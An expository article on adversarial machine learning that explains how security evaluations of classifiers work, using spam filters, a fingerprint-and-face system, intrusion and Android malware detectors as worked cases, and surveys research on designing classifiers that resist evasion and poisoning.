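# From finding a classifier's weaknesses to building a secure one

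## What a security evaluation of a classifier does and what it leaves undone

A classifier is a rule that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. In machine learning, an algorithm derives this rule from examples whose class people already know. To build a spam filter, for example, a designer collects emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate and chooses features that a computer can read off an email, such as which of 20,000 words it contains. The algorithm then gives each word a weight, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. When a new email arrives, the filter adds the weights of its words to a constant and sends the email to the spam folder if the total is zero or more.

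Some classifiers check fingerprints, flag intrusions in network traffic or detect malicious software, and somebody gains when they fail. A security evaluation simulates what that person might do, usually before the classifier goes into service, and measures how far its performance falls. The study of such attacks and of defenses against them is called adversarial machine learning. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that research on attacks has flourished while progress on defenses has been comparatively slow.

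A filter with four words can show most of the difficulty. Suppose training produces the weights +3 for "pills", +2 for "winner", −2 for "meeting" and −2 for "agenda", with a constant of −1. An email containing "pills" and "winner" scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so the filter marks it as spam.

A designer ordinarily tests such a filter by training it on some of the marked emails and counting its errors on the rest. That count predicts how the filter will do only if future email resembles the collection. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) call this the stationarity assumption, meaning that the data that arrive in operation follow the same distribution as the data collected during design. A spammer has an incentive to break it. Misspelling "pills" as "p1lls" takes 3 points off the score, and adding the word "meeting" takes off 2 more, so the email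 scores −1 and reaches the inbox. The measured error rate may still be accurate for email that nobody has tampered with.

### Evasion and poisoning

This spammer changes the messages the filter receives but not the filter itself. Researchers call manipulating the inputs to a trained classifier evasion. An input altered on purpose to make the classifier misclassify it is an adversarial example. The term spread after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues fooled image-recognition networks with changes almost invisible to people, but *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the phenomenon back to work on spam filters in 2004.

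Poisoning happens earlier, in the data the classifier learns from. Many filters retrain on incoming mail, which gives outsiders some influence over the next version. Biggio and Roli cite Nelson and colleagues, who showed that spam stuffed with innocent words can teach a filter to block legitimate email. In the four-word filter, enough spam containing "meeting" and "agenda" would raise the weights of those two words until ordinary office mail landed in the spam folder.

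Simulating poisoning takes much more computation than simulating evasion. For evasion, the classifier stays fixed and the evaluator searches for an input that it misclassifies. Poisoning is a nested problem, in which the evaluator chooses some poisoned examples, trains a classifier on them, measures the damage on clean data, then adjusts the examples and trains again. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still includes both attacks as standard categories. It describes the field's subject as attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, which has no direct counterpart in conventional software.

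### The adversary model

An evaluation has to begin with a description of the attacker, because nobody can simulate an attack in general. Biggio and colleagues propose a four-part description.

The attacker's goal may be an integrity violation (malicious inputs pass as legitimate), an availability violation (legitimate users lose access) or a privacy violation (the attacker extracts confidential information from the classifier). The goal also includes how specific the attack is. For example, a spammer may want to get one particular email past the filter, or as much spam as possible.

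An attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the kind of decision rule it produces, the learned parameters, and any feedback the classifier gives to test queries. A spammer who knows the exact weights can immediately pick the two most useful word changes. One who knows only that the filter counts words has to guess, or train a substitute filter on similar mail and attack that.

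The attacker's capability covers whether they can alter training data or only the inputs in operation, how many examples they can alter and of which class, and which features they can change and within what limits. The limits on features depend on the application. For example, a malware author can add instructions that never run but cannot delete the part that does the damage.

The attack strategy then follows from the other three, on the assumption that the attacker acts rationally. Biggio and Roli write it as an optimization problem:

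$$\mathcal{D}_c^{\star} \in \underset{\mathcal{D}_c' \in \Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)}{\arg\max}\; \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_c', \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the attacker's starting material, such as a batch of spam. The set $\Phi(\mathcal{D}_c)$ contains every manipulated version the attacker is able to produce, $\theta$ is what the attacker knows, and $\mathcal{A}$ measures how well a version serves the attacker's goal. The best attack $\mathcal{D}_c^{\star}$ is the version that maximizes $\mathcal{A}$.

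To turn this description into a measurement, Biggio and colleagues drop the stationarity assumption only for the data the attack affects. They treat the examples of each class as a mixture of untouched ones, which follow the original distribution, and manipulated ones, which come from the simulated attack. The evaluator builds a test set (or, for poisoning, a training set) from that mixture, measures performance as usual, then repeats the process with a stronger attacker, such as one who can change ten words instead of five. The result is a curve of performance against attack strength. Biggio and colleagues applied the method to a spam filter, a biometric identity check and a network intrusion detector, and found that two classifiers that perform equally well on ordinary data can have very different curves.

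Security researchers call the stated assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge and capability a threat model. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defense, because a claim of security without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could, for example, flip bits in the memory that holds the classifier. The threat model also determines which attacks count as breaking the defense. If a designer claims robustness only to image changes below a certain total size, a successful attack that uses another kind of change may be important, but it doesn't refute the claim.

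Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that designers should assume the attacker knows how the whole system works. The designer may keep a small secret, such as a new random number for each input, but only if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

### Two arms races

Without a security evaluation, the attacker moves first, studying the classifier and finding a way around it. The designer then studies the new attack samples and retrains the classifier on them, perhaps adding features to detect the new attack. Biggio and colleagues call this the reactive arms race. Biggio and Roli illustrate it with image spam. Around 2005, spammers began putting their messages in attached images to evade filters that read text. Filter makers responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers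 then added random noise to the images, much as websites distort letters to keep spam programs out. Researchers turned to classifiers that use low-level visual features. Image spam has since declined, and spammers have moved on to other tricks.

In the proactive arms race, before deployment, the designer identifies the relevant threats, simulates the attacks, devises countermeasures where the damage warrants them, and repeats the process. Biggio, Fumera and Roli claim that this slows each round of the reactive race, because the attacker needs more time, skill and resources to find an attack that still works. They don't promise that it ends the race. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) describes prevention and reaction as two separate schools of research, with the preventive school treating the contest as static and to be settled before the system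 goes live.

Separating the two approaches is probably unhelpful in practice. In a companion paper, *Pattern recognition systems under attack* (2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli argue for using them together, and Biggio and Roli accept that reacting can be more convenient and effective in some applications. Unlike reaction, simulation is also limited to attacks that somebody has already thought of. Most lists of possible attacks drawn up in 2004 would have omitted image spam.

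### The problem left open in 2014

In both races, the designer "devises countermeasures", a step that includes most of the hard work. Biggio and colleagues name three open issues in their introduction: analyzing the vulnerabilities of classification algorithms, developing methods to assess security against the corresponding attacks, and developing design methods that guarantee security. Their framework addresses the first two. They write that an evaluation may suggest specific countermeasures, but that the design of secure classifiers "remains a distinct open problem".

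To build a classifier, a designer collects data, preprocesses them, extracts and selects features, chooses a model and measures its performance. The framework changes only the last step, though the measurements can then guide the choice among existing models. If one filter's curve falls more slowly than another's, that is a good reason to deploy the first. But the framework gives no method for building a third filter better than both.

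The paper only sketches the other stages. Designers could filter attack samples out of the training data, prefer features that are hard to manipulate, and use learning algorithms that tolerate some contamination. They could also add simulated attacks to the training set, and the paper reports encouraging preliminary results from doing so. It leaves the rest to future work. It also acknowledges that the evaluation's results depend on the data at hand and that the framework gives only high-level guidance on how to simulate attacks in a particular application.

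### What "secure" would mean

A design problem needs a target, and for evasion later work supplied a precise one. Take an input $x$ and collect in a set $\mathcal{U}(x)$ all the altered versions that the threat model lets the attacker produce. Montasser's thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), calls this the perturbation set. For images it often contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. For the four-word filter it might contain every email that differs from the original in at most two words. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, define the robust risk of a classifier $h$ as

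$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\text{some } z \in \mathcal{U}(x) \text{ has } h(z) \neq y\big]$$

The pair $(x,y)$ is an input and its true class, drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $h(z)$ is the class that the classifier gives to the altered input $z$. Robust risk is the probability that a random input has at least one allowed alteration that the classifier gets wrong. Montasser and colleagues write the same probability as an average, counting an input as 1 if the classifier gets any allowed alteration wrong and as 0 otherwise. When $\mathcal{U}(x)$ contains only $x$, robust risk is the ordinary error rate.

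The filter correctly flags the spam email with "pills" and "winner" in an ordinary test, but the email is counted as an error under robust risk because a two-word change gets it past the filter.

Under this definition, a classifier is secure against evasion when its robust risk is low for a perturbation set that covers what real attackers can do. A filter that blocks every email is impossible to evade, but it isn't secure in this sense because it misclassifies all legitimate mail, which makes its robust risk equal to the share of legitimate mail. A filter with low risk for two-word changes may still have high risk for three-word changes. The definition doesn't cover poisoning, since Montasser and colleagues assume training data that no attacker has altered and require robustness only at test time.

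### Why a classifier's error is unlike a software bug

The word "vulnerability" comes from computer security, where finding a flaw in conventional software is often a good part of the work of fixing it. In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) describe the normal case, in which a programmer made a mistake and, once somebody has found it, a fairly simple and local change to the code corrects it. A learned model rarely has one place where such a change could be made, because data shaped its behavior.

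The spammer got past the four-word filter by misspelling "pills" and adding "meeting", so the designer might patch the filter by setting the weight of "meeting" to zero. The spammer then adds "agenda" instead, and the email again scores −1. Meanwhile, a legitimate email about a meeting to discuss the winner of a contract, which used to score 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, now scores 1 and goes to the spam folder. Each weight reflected the training emails reasonably well, and the weakness came from how the weights add up. A deep network has far more parameters, and hardly any of them has a meaning as clear as "this word occurs".

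Repairs to real classifiers have also been only partly successful and have had drawbacks. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to make image classifiers less vulnerable to subtle noise. The winning entry needed extra training on over a billion images, its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, and the same kinds of alteration still worked more than half of the time. They also cite early indications that securing a model against one technique can make it more vulnerable to another. For example, a defense against hiding a tank in an image may make it easier to trick the model into detecting a tank where there is none.

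The contrast has exceptions in both directions. Lohn and Hoffman point to Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws whose fixes took a long time to arrive and made machines run slower. Systems built around a classifier also contain ordinary code, and Biggio and colleagues describe evasions that exploit only a parsing error in the steps before the classifier, which a programmer can patch like any other bug.

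It also gets harder to say what has the flaw. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021) ran a thought experiment in which flaws in machine learning receive CVE identifiers, the catalog numbers of publicly known software vulnerabilities. They considered assigning these identifiers to learning algorithms and to trained models. The choice matters for repair because, if the flaw is in the algorithm, a replacement model trained with it may well have the same weakness.

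A successful attack doesn't show whether the fault lies in the learning method or in the features. Biggio and Roli distinguish two situations that look identical from outside. Sometimes the altered input lands in a region of feature space where the classifier had hardly any training data, and a better learning method can fix this. In other cases the altered input has the same features as genuine members of the wrong class, so no learning method can tell them apart. Image spam evaded text-only filters this way because the messages contained no words for the filters to weigh, so the filter makers needed new features.

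### One attack against every attack

An evaluator can show that a classifier is insecure on an input $x$ by finding one $z$ in $\mathcal{U}(x)$ that it misclassifies, but to show that it is secure there, they must establish that it classifies every $z$ in $\mathcal{U}(x)$ correctly. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack succeeds.

With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a single email has about 200 million variants that differ from it in at most two words. If a filter just adds up weights, an evaluator can find the best attack by sorting the weights instead of checking every variant. Most other classifiers have no such shortcut, and Carlini and colleagues note that computing the worst case exactly is often possible in theory but usually intractable.

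Random testing doesn't help much in finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the difference, whereas an attacker who searches for the failure may find it quickly.

An evaluation gives a lower bound on the classifier's robust risk. If simulated attacks succeed on 30 percent of the test inputs, the robust risk on those inputs is at least 30 percent, and a better attack could raise that figure. Biggio and Roli describe attacks with perfect knowledge of the classifier as giving empirical upper bounds on the damage. These attacks do assume the most an attacker could know, but they give an upper bound only if the evaluator has also found the best attack available with that knowledge.

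Biggio and Roli describe an evaluation that made a classifier look secure largely because the attack was too weak. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it. Their most aggressive attack succeeded with only 0.025 percent of the malicious files. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the classifier's complex nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert. Biggio and Roli concluded that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one. With colleagues, they evaded nonlinear classifiers without much trouble by following the gradient of the classifier's score, which shows how to change the features so that the score moves fastest. Šrndić and Laskov later used that method to show that PDF detectors of this type were vulnerable.

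Countermeasures make this problem worse because each one produces a new classifier, and the recorded attacks targeted the old one. If those attacks now fail, the countermeasure may have removed the weakness or only moved it elsewhere. The relevant test is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as an attack built after the designer has completely specified the defense, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defense and is limited only by the threat model. If the designer then modifies the defense, an adaptive attack has to take the modification into account.

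They also recommend trying many attacks and counting only the most harmful one for each input. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the inputs, reporting them separately gives a failure rate of 50 percent for each, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds on every input.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that adaptive attacks had by then become the accepted standard for judging defenses. It adds that these attacks cannot be automated, because each needs careful tuning to a particular defense. If a designer changes the classifier, somebody therefore has to work out by hand how to attack the new version, because rerunning the old evaluation is not enough.

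## Worked cases: a spam filter, a biometric system and an intrusion detector

In each of their three 2014 evaluations, Biggio and colleagues took the role of a designer who has to choose or judge a classifier, and compared its performance under a simulated attack with its performance in an ordinary test.

### Eight spam filters

In the spam case, a designer has to pick one of eight filters, all of which add up word weights like the four-word filter above. Four are trained with a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The other four are trained with logistic regression, which fits the probability that an email is spam. The four filters in each group use vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words, respectively.

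The emails come from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam messages. Biggio and colleagues trained every filter on the first 10,000 messages in chronological order and tested it on the next 10,000.

The simulated spammer knows all the weights and may change up to a fixed number of words in each email. The spammer works through the vocabulary from the largest absolute weight down, hiding words that count toward spam and inserting words that count toward legitimate mail, until reaching the limit. Biggio and colleagues did this to every spam email in the test set, changing only the word lists that the filters receive, not the emails.

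Blocking a legitimate email usually does more harm than letting spam through, so the spam filter evaluation only covers thresholds where the filter blocks at most 10 percent of legitimate mail. It measures performance as the area under the curve of the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail blocked, over that range. Scores run from 0 for a filter that catches no spam to 0.1 for a perfect filter.

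Without an attack, the eight filters performed almost identically. Under attack, the performance of all eight fell to zero after 30 to 50 changed words, at which point every spam email in the test got through. They declined at very different speeds, and logistic regression with 20,000 words stayed clearly ahead of the others throughout the decline. The security evaluation therefore gives the designer a reason to prefer that filter that an ordinary test doesn't, and the designer can choose it without losing accuracy on ordinary mail.

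That filter also fails completely against a spammer who changes enough words, and the paper does not explain why it lasted longest. A larger vocabulary might have helped by spreading the evidence over more words, but the SVM with the same 20,000 words did worse, so vocabulary size can't be the whole reason.

### A fingerprint and a face

In the second case, a user claims an identity and presents a finger and a face. A program called a matcher compares the fingerprint with the stored one and returns a similarity score, and another matcher does the same for the face. A fusion rule then combines the two scores into a decision. Many people believed such systems were harder to fool than a single check, because an impostor would have to fake both traits.

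Biggio and colleagues tested this belief on a common fusion rule, the likelihood ratio. The rule asks how much more likely the two scores are if the user is genuine than if the user is an impostor. They treated the scores as independent within each class, so the rule accepts the user when

$$\frac{p(x_{\text{fing}}\mid\text{genuine})}{p(x_{\text{fing}}\mid\text{impostor})}\cdot\frac{p(x_{\text{face}}\mid\text{genuine})}{p(x_{\text{face}}\mid\text{impostor})}\;\geq\; t$$

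where $x_{\text{fing}}$ and $x_{\text{face}}$ are the scores and $t$ is the threshold. The product already suggests the problem. Suppose $t$ is 10 and an impostor's fake fingerprint gets a score that is 5,000 times likelier for a genuine user. The impostor's own face gets a score that is 50 times likelier for an impostor. The product is 5,000/50 = 100, and the system lets the impostor in.

The scores came from a set published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covering 517 people. Each matcher had compared every person with their own record once and with the records of the other 516. Biggio and colleagues fitted the rule on 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. Making fake fingers and faces takes a lot of work, so they assumed the fakes were perfect and simulated each one by replacing the impostor's score on the faked trait with the genuine user's score.

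At the threshold evaluated, the system accepts 90 percent of genuine users and one impostor in 1,000. A perfect fake of the face raised the false acceptance rate from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, and a perfect fake of the fingerprint raised it to about 70 percent. A designer who considers such fakes realistic should reject the system for any use that needs security, since an impostor can get past it by faking one trait. The evaluation does not provide a better fusion rule.

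The importance of the 0.70 depends on the assumption that the fakes are perfect, which Biggio and colleagues themselves said might be too pessimistic. They and others later tested that assumption on fakes people had made, and the results also matter for the design of fusion rules.

### An intrusion detector that learns from its own traffic

The third case is about poisoning an intrusion detector. The detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything unusual. Its operators periodically retrain it on new, unlabeled traffic, so an outsider can send packets that end up in the training data.

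The detector represents a packet by 256 numbers, which record how often each possible byte value occurs in it. The learning method is a one-class SVM, which trains on examples of a single class, in this case normal packets. It compares a new packet $x$ with a training packet $x'$ through a similarity function called a kernel:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\big(-\gamma\,\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\big)$$

The designer has to choose $\gamma$, which controls how fast similarity falls with distance. For two points at a squared distance of 4, the similarity is about 0.14 if $\gamma$ is 0.5 and about 0.96 if $\gamma$ is 0.01.

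The attacker plans to break in later and wants the detector to treat the intrusion as normal. The detector uses byte counts, which ignore the order of the bytes, so a harmless packet can look identical to an intrusive one. Biggio and colleagues simulated the best case for the attacker by copying the byte counts of the test intrusions into the training data, without building any packets. The legitimate traffic came from a web server in 2006. They trained the detector on 20,000 packets from the first day and tested it on 20,000 from the second day plus 205 malicious samples. They then repeated this with more poisoned examples each time, up to half of the training data.

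With clean training data, the detector with $\gamma = 0.5$ did slightly better than the one with $\gamma = 0.01$. Once about 1 percent of the training data was poisoned, the detector with $\gamma = 0.5$ did worse, and its performance dropped sharply from there. With $\gamma = 0.01$, performance hardly changed until the poisoned share passed 30 percent, and then declined slowly. The designer should therefore choose 0.01 despite the small loss of accuracy, unless an attacker cannot realistically supply more than 1 percent of the training data.

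This time the paper gives a reason. With a large $\gamma$, the learned function forms a narrow peak around every training example, including the poisoned ones, and the later intrusions land on the peaks around the poisoned examples. A small $\gamma$ makes the function smoother, so a minority of odd examples barely raises it. Of the three cases, this one comes closest to design advice, because the designer can see which way to adjust $\gamma$. But it concerns one setting of an existing algorithm, and with only two values tested, it is unknown whether an intermediate value would be better than both.

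The designer chose one of eight spam filters and one of two kernel settings for the intrusion detector, and had good reason to reject the biometric system's fusion rule, but none of the three evaluations produced a new model.

### Two filters with three words

A smaller example shows what changes when a designer does try to remove a weakness. Two filters look for the same three words and mark an email as spam if its score is above 0. Filter A gives the words weights of 4, 1 and 1, filter B gives each word a weight of 2, and both add a constant of −2.5. A spam email with all three words scores 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 on either filter.

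| Spam email contains | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| all three words | 3.5 (caught) | 3.5 (caught) |
| second and third only | −0.5 (missed) | 1.5 (caught) |
| third only | −1.5 (missed) | −0.5 (missed) |
| first only | 1.5 (caught) | −0.5 (missed) |

The spammer can evade A by hiding only the first word, but has to hide two words to evade B, because the email still scores 1.5 with one hidden. B would therefore rank above A in a security evaluation. But the spammer can still get past B, and evening out the weights also reduces accuracy somewhat, because B misses an ordinary spam email that A would catch, one containing only the first word.

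The designer could try to recover this loss by raising B's constant to −1.5. An email with only the first word then scores 0.5, and the spammer has to hide all three words. But the filter now also blocks every legitimate email that contains any of the three, while A would let through one containing only the second. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often legitimate mail uses these words and how much effort a spammer will put in, and the list of successful attacks on A includes neither.

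### Hints for each step of design

The 2014 paper makes brief suggestions for the other steps of design, such as removing attack samples before training. This is the natural remedy for the poisoned intrusion detector, but it is difficult because the attacker deliberately sends packets that do no harm so that nobody discards them.

A spam filter can make its features harder to manipulate by using inexact string matching, which would still recognize "pills" in "p1lls". This counters disguised words but not the insertion of innocent ones. Biometric systems often add features that check whether a finger or face is alive. An attacker who influences the data may also steer the designer toward features that are easy to manipulate. Biggio and colleagues therefore want designers to select features both for robustness and for how well they separate the classes.

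For the learning method, they suggest using robust statistics, whose estimates change little when a limited part of the data is bad. They also suggest training on simulated attacks, which later became central to work on deep networks.

Filter A shows how this last suggestion could work. The designer takes the spam email with the first word hidden, labels it as spam and trains again. One filter that fits the new example has weights of 4, 1.5 and 1.5 and the same constant. It gives the altered email a score of 0.5 and catches it, and it still catches spam with only the first word. The spammer now has to hide two words, as with B. On these emails the new filter is better than both A and B. However, a legitimate email with the second and third words, which scored −0.5 on A, now scores 0.5 and goes to the spam folder. The new filter also misses spam that keeps only the second or third word, because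 the training set contained no email with two hidden words.

### Building the attack into the model of the data

Three years before the 2014 framework appeared in print, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2011) proposed a more general method in *Design of robust classifiers for adversarial environments*. It applies mainly to generative classifiers, which estimate how the inputs of each class are distributed and then pick the class under which a new input is most likely. The method changes those estimates to allow for attacks.

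The 2014 framework builds its test data from the same kind of model, the mixture of untouched and manipulated examples described earlier. With a hidden label $A$ that is true ($T$) for manipulated samples and false ($F$) for the rest, the distribution of inputs $X$ in a class $Y$ is

$$p(X\mid Y)=p(X\mid Y,A{=}T)\,p(A{=}T\mid Y)+p(X\mid Y,A{=}F)\,p(A{=}F\mid Y)$$

The attacked part, $p(X\mid Y,A{=}T)$, comes either from a formula or from a set of simulated attacks. To generate a test set, the evaluator draws a class, decides whether the sample is an attack, and then draws the sample from the corresponding part. In the spam and biometric experiments, every malicious test sample was an attack. In the intrusion experiment, the test data was clean, and attacks made up a growing share of the training data.

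The designer can build the same mixture of untouched and manipulated spam into the classifier. Suppose "pills" occurs in 80 percent of untouched spam and 5 percent of legitimate mail. The word is then missing from 20 percent of untouched spam and 95 percent of legitimate mail, so in an ordinary generative filter its absence multiplies the odds that an email is legitimate by 4.75. If the designer assumes that spammers manipulate a quarter of all spam and always hide this word when they do, the word occurs in 0.75 × 80 = 60 percent of spam and is missing from 40 percent. Its absence then multiplies the odds by only about 2.4, so a spammer gains less by hiding it.

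The 25 percent and the "always" are guesses, however. An evaluator can report the result of each attack separately, but a designer has to choose one mixture and build a classifier around it. When nothing is known about future attacks, the 2011 method uses a uniform distribution, so in the biometric case a faked trait is treated as equally likely to get any score.

### The biometric rule meets real fakes

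Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, from the same group, tested such guesses in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems* (2016). They collected the scores of fakes that people had actually made, including fingers cast in silicone, latex, gelatin and alginate, printed photographs of faces, and wearable masks. Most scored between impostors and genuine users, so the perfect-fake assumption was usually too pessimistic. Latex fingers worked much better than alginate ones, and photographs taken with the victim's cooperation came close to perfect.

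They modeled the score of a fake as a blend of a genuine score and an impostor score:

$$S^{F}=\alpha S^{G}+(1-\alpha)S^{I}$$

The fake is perfect when $\alpha = 1$ and achieves nothing when $\alpha = 0$. The blend $\alpha$ is random, and its average and spread depend on the kind of fake. Varying these two numbers lets an evaluator simulate fakes that nobody has made yet. It also gives the designer a more realistic attacked part for the mixture, and the 2016 paper presents new fusion rules built this way.

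The test used newer collections of fakes that had not been used to build the model. Each rule was set to reject 2 percent of genuine users. The overall rates below give half the weight to impostors without a fake, a quarter to fake fingerprints and a quarter to fake faces. All figures are percentages of attempts the system wrongly accepted, averaged over 25 runs.

| Fusion rule | Fake fingerprints | Fake faces | Overall, real fakes | Overall, simulated strong fakes |
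|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the two scores | 23.4 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Ordinary likelihood ratio | 37.8 | 3.1 | 10.2 | 23.4 |
| 2011 rule (uniform assumption) | 47.4 | 5.2 | 13.2 | 25.3 |
| 2016 likelihood ratio | 31.9 | 3.3 | 8.8 | 19.7 |
| 2016 SVM rule | 17.9 | 19.1 | 9.3 | 14.0 |

The 2011 rule, which was meant to make the likelihood ratio more secure, accepted more real fakes than the ordinary version did. An older rule that assumes perfect fakes also did worse, accepting 49.8 percent of the fake fingerprints. The 2016 likelihood ratio improved on the ordinary one, so a better model of the attack did help. The 2016 SVM rule did best against the simulated fakes it had trained on. Against real fakes, the plain product of the two scores, which uses no model of attacks, had the lowest overall rate.

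I wouldn't read too much into the exact ranking, because the results varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 12 to 27 percentage points for the fake fingerprints. But the general pattern fits Biggio and colleagues' warning in the 2016 paper that each secure rule reaches its best trade-off only when the attacks follow the model its designer assumed.

### Evening out the weights

Researchers working on spam filters took a different approach, which does not require guessing the distribution of attacks. If a spammer succeeds by changing the few words with the largest weights, the designer can avoid large weights. Globerson and Roweis (2006) found this too generic because it ignores what matters in a particular task. They treated the problem as a game in which an opponent deletes the features whose loss hurts the classifier most, and trained classifiers to perform as well as possible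 in that worst case. They tested the method on spam and handwritten digits.

Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, worked on ways of spreading the weight over more features. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple Classifier Systems for Robust Classifier Design in Adversarial Environments*, examined whether two standard techniques could also spread the weight. Both techniques train many classifiers and average them. One trains each classifier on a random sample of the training data, and the other uses a random subset of the features. The average of several linear classifiers is also a linear classifier, so the final filter runs as fast as a single one. A word with a huge weight in one classifier is absent from others, so averaging makes the weights more even. Biggio and colleagues described their results as hints that such ensembles could be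 useful.

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) gave a reason why these heuristics should work and turned it into a learning algorithm. Their test case was Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin lists an app's permissions, system calls, network addresses and similar items and adds up their weights, much as a spam filter does with words.

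Demontis and colleagues asked how far an attacker can push down the score $f$ per changed feature. If the altered app $x'$ differs from the original $x$ in $K$ features, then

$$\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{K}\;\leq\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|w_{(k)}|\;\leq\;\max_j |w_j|$$

where $w_{(1)}, w_{(2)}, \dots$ are the weights in descending order of absolute value. The left side is the average drop per change, which can't exceed the average of the $K$ largest weights and therefore can't exceed the largest one. In the three-word example, one change lowers the score by at most 4 on filter A and by at most 2 on filter B. For a fixed total of absolute weights, the largest weight is smallest when all are equal, as in B.

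The resulting algorithm, Sec-SVM, trains an ordinary SVM but puts an upper and a lower limit on every weight. To set the limits, Demontis and colleagues simulated attacks on held-out data and chose the values with the best combination of normal detection and average detection under attack. They gave detection under attack a weight of only 0.01 to avoid sacrificing too much normal detection.

Here a security evaluation is part of the design process and was used to choose two numbers. The idea of limiting the weights came from the inequality, which holds for any linear classifier, whether or not anybody has attacked it.

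Training used 30,000 apps at a time from a collection of 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious ones, and kept 10,000 of more than a million features. All detection rates are for a threshold that flags 1 percent of benign apps. When an attacker who knew every weight changed two features, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60 percent. Sec-SVM's rate fell to the same level after fifteen changes. Without an attack, an averaged ensemble of 50 SVMs had the best detection rate, over 96 percent, and the ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM were slightly behind. Sec-SVM has to keep many redundant features that an ordinary SVM could drop.

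Demontis and colleagues called their method "clearly not bulletproof". With enough changes, a malicious app has almost the same features as a benign one, and no choice of weights can separate the two. They attributed this weakness to the features rather than the learning algorithm. To use only features that an attacker can't remove, they tried a version restricted to the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions. This version detected significantly less malware even without an attack.

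### From changed features to changed apps

The improvement from two changes to fifteen is measured in changes to a list of features, but an attacker has to change the app itself and keep it working. Demontis and colleagues expected this to make evasion harder, since every additional change risks breaking something.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested this with modified apps in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). Every modified app that their software managed to produce evaded its target, either the ordinary detector or Sec-SVM. Evading Sec-SVM took more changed features, as the theory predicts, but this made little difference to the apps themselves, because one change to an app can alter many features at once. They concluded that counting changed features had overestimated the robustness of Sec-SVM. The inequality is still correct, but it only limits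 the damage per feature, and an attacker's effort doesn't have to be proportional to the number of features changed.

Sec-SVM also appears to lose more accuracy in this retest. Before any attack, the ordinary SVM detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set (about 90 percent), while Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (about 69 percent). These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Demontis and colleagues, who used different apps and held false alarms at 1 percent.

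Adding simulated attacks to the training set has a similar problem. Berger (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, retrained Android malware detectors on attacks that only change features, and found the retrained detectors less effective, or completely ineffective, against attacks that change the actual app. Retraining on one attack that changes the app sometimes helped against other attacks that do so. The easy-to-run simulations that Biggio and colleagues used in the spam and intrusion experiments are therefore riskier to train on than to use for comparing models.

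Researchers have since begun to test for the two separately. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a 2025 conference competition for Android malware detectors, which covers attacks on features, attacks on real apps, and gradual changes in apps. To qualify in the track on real apps, a detector must flag no more than 1 percent of benign apps, so it can't win by flagging everything.

The original weakness remains in some malware detectors. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, point out that linear detectors, and many neural networks that use the same kind of feature list, begin by summing contributions from all the features in an app. Enough benign material can therefore outweigh the malicious part, as innocent words did in spam filters more than twenty years ago. Smaller weights only increase the amount of benign material needed. Their detector replaces the sum with a maximum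 and is monotone, meaning that adding features can never lower its malware score. None of the five families of attack in their tests evaded it, but all five only add material to an app. Attackers who remove or disguise features are outside its threat model.

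## Learning theory: what even a perfect attack finder cannot supply

Every evaluation described so far depended on which attacks somebody had thought to simulate and how well they searched. Even a perfect search is not always enough to design a secure classifier. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, studied a designer with an attack finder that finds a successful attack whenever one exists. The designer can make the robust risk as low as they like for some kinds of classifier, but for others, including one of the simplest, no fixed number of attacks is enough.

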